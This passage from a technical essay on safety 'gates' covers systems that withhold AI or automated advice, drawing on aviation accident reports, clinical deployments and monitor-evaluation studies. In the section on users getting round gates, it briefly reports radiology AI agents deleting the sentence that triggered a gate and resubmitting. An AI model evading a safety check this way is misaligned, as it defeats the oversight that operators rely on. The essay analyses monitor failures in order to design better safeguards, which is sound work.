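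Misleading documents were the hardest problem. With both checks in place, 17.4% of the runs that included a misleading document still ended in a serious error. The agents had usually opened the document, and 58% of their seriously wrong written statements cited it as the source. The document was real and belonged to the patient, so it did not violate a rule about provenance. Eminovic and colleagues suggest flagging any statement that conflicts with another source, and asking a person to confirm before an agent closes a task.

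## What the user gets when the gate closes

When a gate closes, the user still has to decide what to do, and whatever is on the screen will affect that decision, even if it is a blank space. In the earlier reactor example, one pressure sensor reads 9.5 bar, another reads 11, and the gate stops a proposal to raise the temperature. The designers could give the operator any of these instead:

| Output | In the reactor example | What the operator can infer | When it suits |
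|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | No advice appears | Nothing for certain, since no change may be needed or the gate may be closed | The user needs no advice and a message would distract |
| Notice | "Advice withheld" | The adviser is not fit to advise at present | The user decides well alone |
| Reason | "Advice withheld: pressure sensors differ by 1.5 bar" | Which information to distrust | The user can investigate the fault |
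| Weaker advice | Both pressures, their trends and a list of options | The facts, without a recommended choice | The user has the skill and time to weigh them |
| Simpler trusted rule | The standing procedure for a suspect pressure reading, such as cutting the heating to a low setting | A safe action, though perhaps a costly one | Engineers have validated a procedure for this state |
| Instruction to verify or hold | "Read the gauge on the vessel before any change" | What would reopen the gate | The process can wait |
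| Escalation | A call to the instrument technician | Someone else is now involved | That person is available in time |

Designers can combine these outputs. One line could give the reason and ask the operator to read the gauge.

The reason the gate closed is probably the most useful item, because nobody knew about the drift until the two sensors disagreed. Other monitors give less useful reasons. A novelty detector may only be able to report that the input is unfamiliar, which gives an operator nothing to check. The simpler rule has to work without the first sensor's suspect reading, because setting the heating from it would repeat the adviser's mistake.

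### Silence

Silence is most dangerous when the system normally produces output only if it finds a problem. Suppose a hospital system alerts staff to a dangerous infection, and its gate is open for 900 of 1,000 patients. Twenty of those 900 are infected, and the system raises an alert for 18 of them. The gate is closed for the other 100 patients, of whom 20 are also infected, because unusual patients are often very ill.

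If there are no false alarms, staff see no alert for 982 patients, of whom 22 (2.2%) are infected. The system assessed 882 of these patients, of whom 0.2% are infected, but not the other 100, of whom 20% are infected. Staff cannot tell the two groups apart unless they are notified which patients the system did not assess. Similarly, on Air France flight 447, the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the software had rejected the airspeed readings as invalid.

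Silence is reasonable when users know in advance that no advice will come. TCAS II gives a descending aircraft no spoken traffic advisories below 400 feet, but crews can learn that limit in training, and the traffic display stays on.

Notices can also cause problems if they interrupt people. COMPOSER, the sepsis predictor, gave no score for about a quarter of non-septic hours in intensive care. In a 20-bed unit that is around five patients at any time, and staff would not tolerate an alarm for each. A grey mark beside the patient's name would give them the same information without interrupting them.

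### Telling people that the model has deferred

Two experiments suggest that people decide differently after an AI defers to them than they would have alone. Simulations of deferral usually assume there is no difference.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The task is hard because the animals may be distant, camouflaged or partly out of frame. Each participant judged 80 images, and the model had deferred on all of them because its score fell in an unreliable range. The researchers varied the message that appeared with each image.

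| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.)

The notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, perhaps because people took it as a sign of a difficult image and looked harder. Adding the model's prediction did harm, but the researchers had chosen the images so that the model was right on only half of them. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. At those rates, showing the prediction helps only if the model is right more than about 63% of the time. The model was right on 57.7% of all the test images on which it deferred, so showing its predictions on all of them would probably still have done slight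 harm.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that the result will hold for other data and users. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better with the notice, but a sample of two is weak evidence.

The second experiment is less encouraging. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 American clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause it, alone or together, so every case required three treatment decisions. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. About half the clinicians saw the model's score for every condition. The others saw "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong score. They also saw it in place of a few correct scores, because real gates make mistakes.

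The table covers only the conditions whose scores the gate would withhold. Its last two rows show the share of unneeded treatments that clinicians gave and the share of needed treatments they omitted.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra omissions. For every 100 needed treatments, clinicians omitted 11 more when the model deferred than when they had no AI. Jabbour and colleagues think omissions may be the more harmful error in this illness.

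They suggest that clinicians may have interpreted the deferral as "no disease", even though each had ticked a box acknowledging that the model might or might not suspect the condition. Alternatively, the scores still on display may have drawn attention to the other conditions. That could explain the difference from the wildlife experiment, where there was only one prediction to hide. If so, a gate that withholds part of an answer is riskier than one that withholds all of it, and the notice should name the unresolved condition, for example "pneumonia not assessed". Neither experiment tested such wording. Everyone also did the cases without AI first, so fatigue may account for some of the extra omissions.

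Experience with decision-support tools may help. Omissions rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used one and 2 points among those who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

To set the gate's limits, designers should measure how well people decide without advice while the closed-gate message is on the screen. In this experiment the figure was 55% with the message and 62% without it, although a gap of that size could be chance.

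### Evidence instead of a recommendation

A closed gate can also hide only the conclusion and still show the user the evidence. Zhang tested something close to this with 32 professional pilots, who used one of four versions of a tool for choosing a diversion airport. One version showed only data about nearby airports. Another recommended the best ones. A third gave hints throughout the flight, such as a warning of a storm on the route, but didn't recommend an airport. The fourth combined hints with recommendations.

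In one simulated flight, the tool rated Hanover best because it ignored heavy traffic there. Significantly more pilots chose Hanover with recommendations than with plain data. Hints misled fewer pilots than recommendations did, but more than plain data did. Recommendations saved no time compared with hints, because pilots had to check the recommendations.

Pilots also liked the plain version, because much of the work in a diversion is collecting information from several places. A good display of the evidence may therefore preserve much of a tool's value when the gate closes. The comparison is rough, with only about eight pilots per version, and it covers a recommender that had a blind spot but sound data. When the data are faulty, as with the reactor's pressure, the display needs to mark the suspect reading.

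### Escalation in Thai eye clinics

Escalation creates extra work for someone, even if it sounds like the safe choice. The best-documented example is Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used the system.

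Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the images to a specialist, often several weeks' worth at once. Results typically came back one to two weeks later. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* puts the whole wait at up to ten weeks, and the AI was meant to cut it to ten minutes.

The system gated on data validity by rejecting any image below a quality threshold. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans, so the threshold made sense in principle. But nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, *MIT Technology Review*'s 2020 article on the study. If each patient had one photograph per eye and needed both, a 20% rejection rate would affect 20% to 40% of patients,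 depending on how often both images failed together.

Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they saw no sign of disease in the rejected image. Some spent time retaking photographs or editing them. Editing is worrying because it might get an image past the check without adding information about the eye.

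For these patients, the fallback was arguably worse than the old service. Previously, a specialist would have reviewed the imperfect photograph remotely and could sometimes have cleared the patient without them having to travel. The nurses could do part of that job themselves, as most felt able to recognise an abnormal eye, though not to judge how severe the disease was.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a larger study in Thailand's national screening programme, from December 2018 to March 2020, in which regional specialists re-read every image as a safety mechanism. Ungradable images were still a reason for referral, alongside disease and poor eyesight, and 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) were referred for one of these reasons. That total doesn't show how many had to travel because of a bad photograph. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*,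 a commentary on the study, lists supposed benefits that remain open questions, including more objective decisions about ungradable images.

Rejected images could go to a human grader first, so that only patients whom the grader could not clear would have to travel. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a similar use of graders in an evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes in England's screening programme. Software took over the first reading, and human graders assessed every case it marked as diseased and a random 10% of those it cleared.

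### When support disappears

Gates tend to close in unusual conditions, when operators most want help. Operators who have followed good advice for years may also be out of practice at deciding alone.

When the gate closes, users lose advice that may have been bad, but whether they benefit also depends on how accurate they are without it. In the earlier worked example, the gate helped operators who were right in 80% of upsets and broke even at 62.5%. If years of relying on the advice reduced their accuracy to 55%, the gate would do harm, even if the monitors, limits and recommender stayed the same.

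There is reasonable evidence that people cope worse when automation fails if they had been relying on more of it. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared different degrees of automated support. More support went with better performance while the automation worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51) and worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34). The effect seemed strongest where one system only analysed information and the other also helped to choose an action. Six experiments made this comparison, and the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, although only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a failure. An AI recommender helps to choose actions, so it is the more worrying kind of system.

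Most participants were students, and they faced a complete breakdown, whereas a gate can give users notice and a reason. Experiments like these can capture people losing track of a situation, but not people losing skills over years. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis, doubt that such data can predict performance in complex real systems.

Some newer work restates the trade-off without measuring it again. Johnson (2025) does so for industrial systems. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page poster from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, calls for a safe fallback state and warns that automation leaves people less able to take over.

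Zhang did measure a change over time, on a simpler task. As 47 people worked through 50 short decisions with AI help, they agreed with the AI more often, copied more of its errors and spent less time on each decision. This happened even when the researchers spread the work over ten sessions with breaks of at least an hour. Growing reliance would reduce the practice that maintains skill, though it is not itself a loss of skill.

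### Making the loss less sudden

Designers can withdraw support in steps, as TCAS II does near the ground. The meta-analysis suggests removing the recommended action first and keeping the analysis. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) used a control task to explore whether intermediate levels of automation keep operators involved. But the meta-analysis found no intermediate level that was best overall. It also compared fixed levels of support, so it can't show whether stepping down during an upset works. Stepping down may itself be disruptive. When something disrupted the move from normal flight to emergency, Zhang's pilots tended to slip back into checking the tool's answers instead of reasoning towards their own.

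Early notice works if conditions deteriorate slowly. Suppose the reactor's two pressure sensors differ by 0.18 bar, the difference grows by 0.01 bar an hour, and the gate closes at 0.3 bar. The system can warn the operator that advice will probably stop in 12 hours, which leaves time to call a technician. Operators can also tell from the schedule when a planned start-up will close the gate. But a pump can fail without warning, so operators also need a current picture of the process before anything goes wrong. The hints in Zhang's study served this purpose, because pilots could use them to prepare a plan during normal flight.

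Neither measure restores a skill that operators have already lost. They need practice without advice to regain it, and a plant could provide some by deliberately closing the gate in some routine cases. In the worked example, the advice is right in 95% of normal cases and operators in 90%, so withholding it in one normal case out of 20 would add about 2.5 errors per 1,000 normal cases. That increase may be acceptable, but operators would get practice only in normal running. They need a simulator to practise handling upsets without risking damage to the plant.

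None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained people with failures of the automation, although earlier research had found that such training affects how people work with it. Operators who rehearse may therefore do better than the results suggest. Advice can also build skill in people who start with little, and several Thai nurses hoped to learn from the system's readings. How much rehearsal operators need depends partly on how often the gate closes. Daily closures give them regular practice, but if the gate closes only once a year, they have to get nearly all their practice in a simulator.

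## How gates fail

The best evidence on how gates fail comes from airliner accident reports. The warning and flight guidance systems in these accidents followed fixed rules and did not use AI, but each had a gate that used the aircraft's state to determine whether the pilots got the output. Flight recordings let investigators reconstruct much of what those rules did.

### An aircraft in "flight mode" on the ground

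On 5 June 2007, an MD-83 with 146 people aboard took off from Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted, and its take-off warning did not sound. Flaps and slats are movable wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. On this type of aircraft, the warning is meant to sound if the pilots advance the throttles with these surfaces wrongly set. It works only on the ground, because retracted flaps are normal in cruise.

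*Report IN-022/2007* (2009), the official investigation, traces the silence to a maintenance check in Madrid the night before:

1. Technicians tested the strobe lights, which do not normally flash on the ground. To make them flash, they opened circuit breaker K33, which cut the power to a group of relays.
2. When the nosewheel is on the ground, these relays normally carry current, and the aircraft's systems treat that as the sign that it has landed. Without current, the systems switch to flight mode.
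3. The technicians did not close the breaker afterwards, so the take-off warning was off before the pilots arrived.
4. The pilots skipped the pre-flight test of the warning, both in Madrid and in Lanzarote.
5. At Lanzarote they also forgot to set the flaps.

The pilots raised the nose at about 145 knots, but the aircraft needed 161 knots to avoid a stall with its wings in that configuration. It rolled 63 degrees to the right and 60 degrees to the left. The pilots regained control above 200 knots and landed, and nobody was hurt.

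The open breaker also caused several fault indications during taxiing at both airports, and the copilot tried to reset them without looking for the cause. A different crew had seen the same indications on the same aircraft the day before. They returned to the stand and waited several hours while technicians found the open breaker and closed it. But the technicians recorded a damaged wire that did not exist, which hid the real cause, and the breaker stayed open again after the next night's check.

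Boeing, which had taken over the manufacturer, later added an instruction to tag the breaker while it is open. It also removed the check of the external lights from the frequent inspection that had led technicians to open the breaker so often. These changes cost little, but they depend on people following instructions, and the maintenance manual already called for tags.

A second reading of the state would depend less on discipline. The MD-83 has separate left and right circuits for detecting the ground, and only the left one had lost power. If the gate had turned the warning off only when both circuits indicated flight, the warning would have sounded at Lanzarote. This design would also cause some false alarms. If one circuit stuck in ground mode, the take-off warning could sound in the air whenever the pilots advanced the throttles with the flaps up.

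### Spanair 5022

Fourteen months later, on 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 crashed on take-off from Madrid, killing 154 people. Again the pilots had not set the flaps and slats, and the take-off warning did not sound. The evidence does not establish why the warning failed, or whether the cause was the same as in the earlier incident.

The one strong clue came before the accident flight, when the crew returned to the stand because an air-temperature probe read 104°C. The probe has a heater that should work only in flight. According to *Report A-032/2008* by Spain's civil aviation accident commission (CIAIAC), one relay, R2-5, controls the heater and also supplies the ground signal to the take-off warning. A relay stuck in its flight position could explain both the hot probe and the failed warning.

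Laboratory tests supported only half of this explanation. The relay's heater contacts had fused together at some point and later separated, which could have kept the heater on. But the relay has separate contacts for the take-off warning, and these still worked when the investigators clamped the heater contacts together. The rest of the aircraft also appeared to be in ground mode. In flight mode, for instance, the left engine would have idled faster than the right, but the recordings showed no such difference. A broken wire or a faulty switch on the throttles could also have silenced the warning, but the crash and fire had destroyed too much for the investigators to check. They could not reliably establish why the warning failed.

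The design had two weaknesses. One failed part could disable the warning, and the pilots would get no indication that it had failed. Spanair required crews to test the warning only before the first flight of the day. The flight recorder contained six episodes of probe overheating, none of them on a first flight, so an intermittent fault that affected both systems could have escaped the daily test.

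In October 2008 the European regulator made a test of the warning compulsory before every flight. If the warning fails during the first of six flights in a day, a daily test leaves the next five take-offs unprotected, while a test before each flight would catch the fault before the second. It would still miss a fault that arose between the test and take-off, and crews can skip it, as the Lanzarote crew did with a test already on their checklist. CIAIAC therefore also recommended that new designs either survive any single failure or clearly alert the crew when the warning stops working. The first option requires duplicate parts, and the second adds another alert to the cockpit.

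### The stall warning on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot then disconnected, and the pilot flying the plane raised the nose until the wings lost lift.

Whether a wing stalls depends on its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the air. The A330's stall warning sounds when the highest valid angle-of-attack reading exceeds a threshold. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident-investigation authority BEA, describes two ways this logic stopped the warning.

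The first failure involved the stall warning's threshold, the angle of attack at which it sounds. The threshold depends on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, and it is low at cruising speed because a wing can stall there at a small angle. The angle-of-attack readings were good enough, but the blocked probes gave falsely low speeds, which probably raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, far above the angles recorded at that moment. The crew heard two fragments of a warning, lasting 0.9 and 0.4 seconds. With correct speeds, it should have continued for several seconds.

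The second involved a validity check. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the software treats every angle-of-attack reading as invalid and the stall warning cannot sound. The rule is sensible, because the sensors need enough airflow to read reliably and could otherwise trigger spurious warnings. But during the stall, the aircraft's angle of attack reached about 40 degrees and the measured speeds fell below 60 knots. At least two of the three speed systems had recovered from the icing by then, so the stall itself seems to have caused the low readings that disabled the warning.

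| Pilot's input | Angle of attack | Measured speed | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose down (correct) | Falls, but the aircraft is still stalled | Rises, so the readings become valid | Starts again |
| Nose up (wrong) | Rises | Falls, so the readings become invalid | Stops |

The warning therefore discouraged lowering the nose, which was the right action, and encouraged raising it. It restarted ten times in the last three minutes, and at least twice the pilot seems to have reacted by raising the nose. Every valid angle-of-attack reading until the end of the flight was at least 35 degrees, so each interruption of the warning was a false closure of the gate.

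The validity check did not cause the stall. The crew had not responded when the warning first sounded steadily, and BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain returned and heard it stopping and starting. But the interruptions probably made it harder for him to work out what was happening. BEA recommended reviewing how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds.

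One possible remedy is to keep an active warning on when its data become invalid and cancel it only when a valid reading shows recovery. But if a sensor broke during a brief, genuine warning, the alarm would keep sounding after the danger had passed. Another possible remedy is to apply the 60-knot rule only on the ground, since an airliner at 30,000 feet should never be that slow. The stall warning would then depend on the signal that distinguishes ground from flight, which was the signal that failed at Lanzarote.

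A validity check could stop an AI adviser from working in an emergency. Suppose a hospital system stops scoring patients when their blood-pressure readings are too low to be plausible. The rule would exclude many false readings from loose cuffs, but also real readings from some patients in shock. Before using a validity check, designers should test whether the emergency itself can produce readings that fail it.

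### Guidance that came back by itself

Another gate on the same flight failed in the opposite direction. The *flight director* is a pair of bars on the pilot's main display that show how to move the nose and wings to follow the selected flight path. It is more like an AI recommender than any other system in these accidents, because it proposes an action and the pilot carries it out.

The bars vanished, as they should have, when the airspeed measurements became inconsistent. They returned automatically once two of the speeds were similar again. The autopilot and automatic thrust had also disconnected, but a pilot had to press a button to turn those back on.

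The bars disappeared and returned several times, sometimes with a different target. At first they showed how to hold the cruising altitude. For ten seconds they showed how to climb at 6,000 feet per minute, and later at 1,400. They returned with the 1,400 target four seconds before the main stall warning began, and at that moment they indicated that the nose should be slightly higher, when the pilot needed to lower it.

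BEA could not establish that the pilot followed the bars, but thought they probably influenced him, partly because guidance that disappears and then returns seems more credible, as if the system had checked itself. The new goal appeared only as a small text label, which a busy pilot could easily miss.

The BEA asked the European regulator to review when pilots should have to re-engage the flight director themselves. It also recommended that the flight director's bars either disappear or give suitable guidance during a stall warning. Similarly, an AI adviser could require the user to confirm before the gate reopens after a serious data fault, and it could mark any advice whose goal had changed as new. Confirming would add a task at a busy time, and a user who forgot would go without advice that had become sound again.

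### An advisory at 100 feet

SKYbrary reports a missed closure in which TCAS II issued an advisory at about 100 feet, apparently because of faulty radio-altimeter data. At the rate of an ordinary "descend" advisory, an aircraft at that height would reach the ground in four seconds, less time than pilots have to begin responding.

A gate that relies on a radio altimeter has to distinguish an altimeter that is out of range from one that has failed. Radio altimeters typically work only within about 2,500 feet of the ground, so having no valid reading is normal in cruise. A gate that closed whenever there was no valid reading would block collision advice for most of the flight.

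A second altimeter would help when only one gives a wrong height, but the designers would have to choose what the gate does when the two disagree. If it uses the lower height, a fault can remove good advice from an aircraft that is high enough to use it, and if it uses the higher one, the error at 100 feet can happen again. Comparing both with the landing gear and flap positions could help settle the disagreement, but would add more inputs that can fail.

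### One fault that affects several parts

A *common-cause failure* occurs when one event disables several parts that were supposed to back each other up. The A330 had three airspeed systems, and ice affected all of them within seconds. The ice also made the flight director's test for returning unreliable, because two blocked probes can give the same wrong speed.

If each of three probes fails independently on one flight in 1,000, at least two will fail on about three flights in a million. If ice also blocks all three on one flight in 10,000, the figure rises to about 103 in a million. Adding a fourth probe of the same kind would hardly help, because ice causes nearly all of these failures.

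Mixing equipment from different manufacturers can help. Two months after the accident, Air France replaced two of the three probes on its A330s and A340s with another manufacturer's. The following winter it decided to replace the third as well, which made all three the same again. That can be reasonable, since keeping a worse probe for variety has its own risks.

A measurement based on a different physical principle gives stronger protection. To check the stall-warning threshold after the accident, BEA estimated the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound from its ground speed, the wind and the air temperature, none of which requires a direct reading from the blocked probes. A monitor could make a similar estimate in flight, but the A330 normally calculates the wind from its airspeed, so a blocked probe corrupts the wind figure too. In BEA's worked example, a 30-knot headwind appears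 as a 249-knot tailwind. The monitor would have to use the last wind figure from before the fault, which would become less accurate as the aircraft flew on.

Learned recommenders have the same problem when the gate relies on their data. In Xia's simulated power grid, the gate stopped most unsafe requests only when it also had independent meter readings. These meters cost money to install and maintain, and they sometimes disagree with the main sensors when nothing is wrong, which makes the gate close unnecessarily. Operators can limit the expense by adding meters only for the few measurements where an error would make the advice dangerous.

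Training can also give the recommender and the gate a common cause of failure. If developers train the recommender and a novelty detector on the same historical records, and a sensor was biased throughout those records, both will treat the biased readings as normal. If an accurate sensor later replaces it, the detector could flag correct readings as unfamiliar and close the gate.

### Thresholds that go stale

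A threshold is usually based on past readings from a particular process and model. If either changes, the threshold may no longer be suitable.

Suppose a monitor's readings in normal operation follow a bell curve, and engineers set the limit so that 5% of normal readings exceed it. During upsets, readings are three standard deviations higher, so the monitor detects 91% of upsets. The plant then changes its raw material, which shifts all readings by one standard deviation.

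| Readings after the change | Normal cases wrongly closed | Upsets detected |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 91% |
| One standard deviation higher | 26% | 99% |
| One standard deviation lower | 0.4% | 64% |

An upward shift makes the gate keep closing, so operators will soon complain. A downward shift is more dangerous and harder to notice. The gate closes less often, which looks like an improvement, but it now misses 36% of upsets, up from 9%.

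Shifts can be large. In *RESCUE*, the robot monitor's false-alarm rate rose about fivefold in use. A model update can have the same effect even if the process stays the same. If 95% of the old model's answers with at least 90% confidence were right, but only 85% of the new model's are, a gate set at 90% confidence will let through three times as many errors per 100 recommendations released. This can happen even when the new model is more accurate overall.

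The main countermeasure is to treat the model and its thresholds as one product and retest both whenever either changes. To estimate a false-closure rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, engineers need roughly 1,800 normal cases, which takes three months at 20 a day. During this period they can run the new model silently while the old one continues to advise, as long as the old one still suits the process.

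Automatic recalibration is faster but has another risk. If the software resets the limit every week so that 5% of recent readings exceed it, a slowly failing pump's readings will gradually be treated as normal. Keeping a fixed set of reference cases and requiring a person to approve large changes reduces that risk but slows updates.

The assumptions behind a gate can also become outdated. When the MD-80 series entered service, regulators treated the take-off warning as a backup for the crew and did not require the reliability expected of essential equipment. CIAIAC cites 49 accidents worldwide since 1968 that involved a wrong take-off configuration. In a NASA database, it also found 52 reports of pilots who got a configuration warning and avoided an accident. Crews made this mistake more often than the designers had reason to expect, so the backup was more important than its classification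 suggested. CIAIAC recommended that regulators compare such assumptions with experience in service.

### Withholding that falls unevenly

A gate can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for some of the people it serves. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) showed this for abstention in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They tested models on five image and text datasets and let each model decline the cases where its confidence was lowest. Average accuracy on the remaining cases rose, but the accuracy gaps between groups often widened, and for some groups accuracy fell as the model declined more cases.

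A gate that removes low-confidence answers can fail when the model has learned a misleading shortcut. For example, a model might learn to recognise a lung disease from the tube that doctors use to treat it. It will then be confidently wrong about patients who have the disease but no tube yet. The gate leaves those errors in place and may discard some correct answers about such patients.

The following invented figures show the effect on 1,000 patients:

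| Group | Patients | Accuracy without a gate | Advice released | Accuracy of released advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 90% (810 right) | 740 | 97% (720 right) |
| Minority | 100 | 60% (60 right) | 45 | 44% (20 right) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 87% | 785 | 94% |

The minority group gets advice in 45% of cases, compared with 82% for the majority, and the advice it gets is wrong more than half the time. A hospital that looked only at the last row would miss this and conclude that the gate works well.

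Shah, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, found that the same thing can happen when a model predicts a quantity instead of a category. Both papers studied abstention based on the model's own uncertainty. A gate with separate monitors might behave differently, but a novelty detector could easily be uneven across groups, because cases from a small group are more likely to look unfamiliar. In a plant, the "group" might be start-ups or a rarely made product.

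Setting a separate confidence limit for each group would not solve the problem in the table, because a stricter limit makes the minority's results worse. Jones and colleagues had more success when they trained models to reach similar accuracy in every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. This approach requires training data labelled by group, which hospitals may lack or may not be allowed to use, and it can reduce average accuracy. At a minimum, designers can report coverage and accuracy for each group separately, though for small groups they may need months of data before the figures are reliable.

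Groups with equal accuracy may still bear unequal burdens. If a closed gate sends people to another clinic, as happened to patients in Thailand whose eye photographs were rejected, the group with lower coverage has to travel more. A better fallback may then help that group more than a better threshold would.

### Users who get round the gate

Users work around a gate that often blocks them, as the Thai nurses did when they edited rejected photographs. Software can also do this. The radiology agents deleted the sentence that triggered the gate and tried again.

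Users can also bypass a gate when they stop believing it. BEA compared crew reports from 17 incidents in conditions similar to those of Air France 447. The crews noticed the stall warning, but many tended to regard it as inconsistent with the rest of the situation. Brief stall warnings in turbulence had some justification but seldom required strong action, and BEA thought they could make the warning less credible to pilots, who almost never encounter it in training. Users could similarly stop believing an "advice withheld" notice if it usually turns out to be unnecessary.

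A physical bypass can leave a system off for everyone who uses it later. The breaker at Lanzarote had a white band that showed when it was open, but frequent handling had turned the band grey, so the pilots had trouble finding the breaker even when they knew which one to look for. When a Northwest Airlines MD-82 crashed at Detroit in 1987, its take-off warning had no power because of another circuit breaker. Investigators could not determine whether that breaker had failed or someone had opened it.

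A bypass can raise or lower the error rate, depending on which closures people override. In the earlier worked example, the gate reduced the error rate from 8.5% to 6.9% for operators who were right in 90% of normal cases and 80% of upsets. If they overrode every closure, the rate would return to 8.5%. If they could recognise the false closures, those made during normal running, and overrode only those, it would fall slightly, to 6.7%. On average, each override in an upset adds 0.2 errors, while each override in normal running removes 0.05. Overriding therefore reduces errors only if more than four in five of the overridden closures are false, and in this example a third of all closures are false.

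A gate that nobody can override would prevent harmful bypasses, but operators would have no remedy when a broken monitor blocked advice they needed. A compromise is a visible override that expires automatically. The system could record who opened the gate and why, display a reminder, and close the gate again after an hour or at the end of the shift. However, giving a reason takes time, and operators who expect managers to use the record against them may bypass the override procedure too.

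The record of overrides is also useful for finding faults. If operators override one monitor far more than the others and the advice usually proves sound, that monitor's limit is probably too strict. Loosening the limit will make operators less tempted to bypass the gate, but it will also let through some advice that the monitor would have stopped.

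## Testing and approving a gated system

Before operators rely on a gate, its developers need to know how often it closes when it shouldn't, how often it stays open when it should close, and whether people make better decisions with it. Developers learn little about missed closures from daily use, because people rarely investigate bad advice that does no harm.

### What to measure

Two basic measures compare the gate with the true operating state:

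missed-closure rate = bad-state cases with the gate open ÷ all bad-state cases

false-closure rate = good-state cases with the gate closed ÷ all good-state cases

Testers have to judge which states were bad using a source other than the gate's own monitors, such as a simulator's true pressure or an engineer's later review. Otherwise a faulty sensor could make the gate's mistakes look correct. Testers also need separate results for each operating state. Suppose a gate should close during start-ups, and a test contains 990 steady cases and 10 start-ups. A gate that never closed would be right in 99% of cases but miss every start-up.

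*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed measures based on whether the output was wrong rather than whether the state was bad. *Safety gain* covers the errors a monitor stops, *residual hazard* covers the errors it lets through, and *availability cost* covers the sound outputs it stops. These measures also capture bad advice given in good conditions, which reaches the user but does not count as a missed closure.

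*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* used these measures to test three monitors for landing images. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. A novelty monitor compared features such as brightness with those of the training images, and a third examined signals inside the neural network that locates the runway. The table gives results for 2,212 test images. The first three columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last two are calculated from them.

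| Monitors | Errors stopped | Errors released | Sound outputs stopped | Coverage | Error rate of released outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| Internal signals | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 89% | 18.1% |
| Internal signals and position | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 72% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 59% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together stopped almost half of the errors, but they also stopped so many correct outputs that the released ones were hardly more reliable than before. Adding the novelty monitor to the other two cut coverage (the share of outputs released) from 72% to 59% without lowering the error rate of the released outputs. Testers can detect this problem by plotting error rate against coverage as they vary the monitors' limits. *ADMITBench* recommends such curves for advisers that report their confidence.

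Testers should separately measure the delay between the true change in the process and the change on the user's screen, including the time to take new readings, confirm them and run the gate. If confirmation takes 8.5 minutes, as it did for the slowest fault in *OperAItor*, and advice arrives every two minutes, the user gets about four recommendations before the gate can close. Averages hide the longest delays, so testers should also compare the slowest cases with the time available to act.

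None of these measures shows whether people decide better. HFES, the professional society for human factors, recommends testing the person and the AI together. A full comparison needs one group without advice, one with ungated advice and one with gated advice. Researchers can then compare results with the no-advice group to see whether advice helps, and compare the two advice groups to see whether the gate improves on ungated advice.

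### Why rejection counts mislead

Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and two gates each reject 100. If the first gate stops 45 of the wrong ones and the second stops only 5, the second releases nine times as many errors even though both reject the same number of recommendations.

The rejection count can also rise because the recommender gets worse, or because a model keeps resubmitting the same proposal with small corrections. In *OperAItor*'s repeated-decision test, the digital twin accepted the first proposal in only 3% of decisions, yet the plant stopped in as many scenarios as it did with the rule-based checks T0–T3. The twin often rejected plans that would not fully restore the plant, while the rules often rejected incomplete or inconsistent records. The developers therefore warn against using rejection counts to rank methods.

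Rejections are useful for finding faults in the system. *ADMITBench* recommends reporting every check that each proposal failed, and which one it failed first, since one proposal may have several defects. It also recommends counting unreadable answers separately and publishing examples of failures for others to inspect.

### How many rare cases a test needs

Missed closures are hard to measure because they happen in rare states. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

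upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

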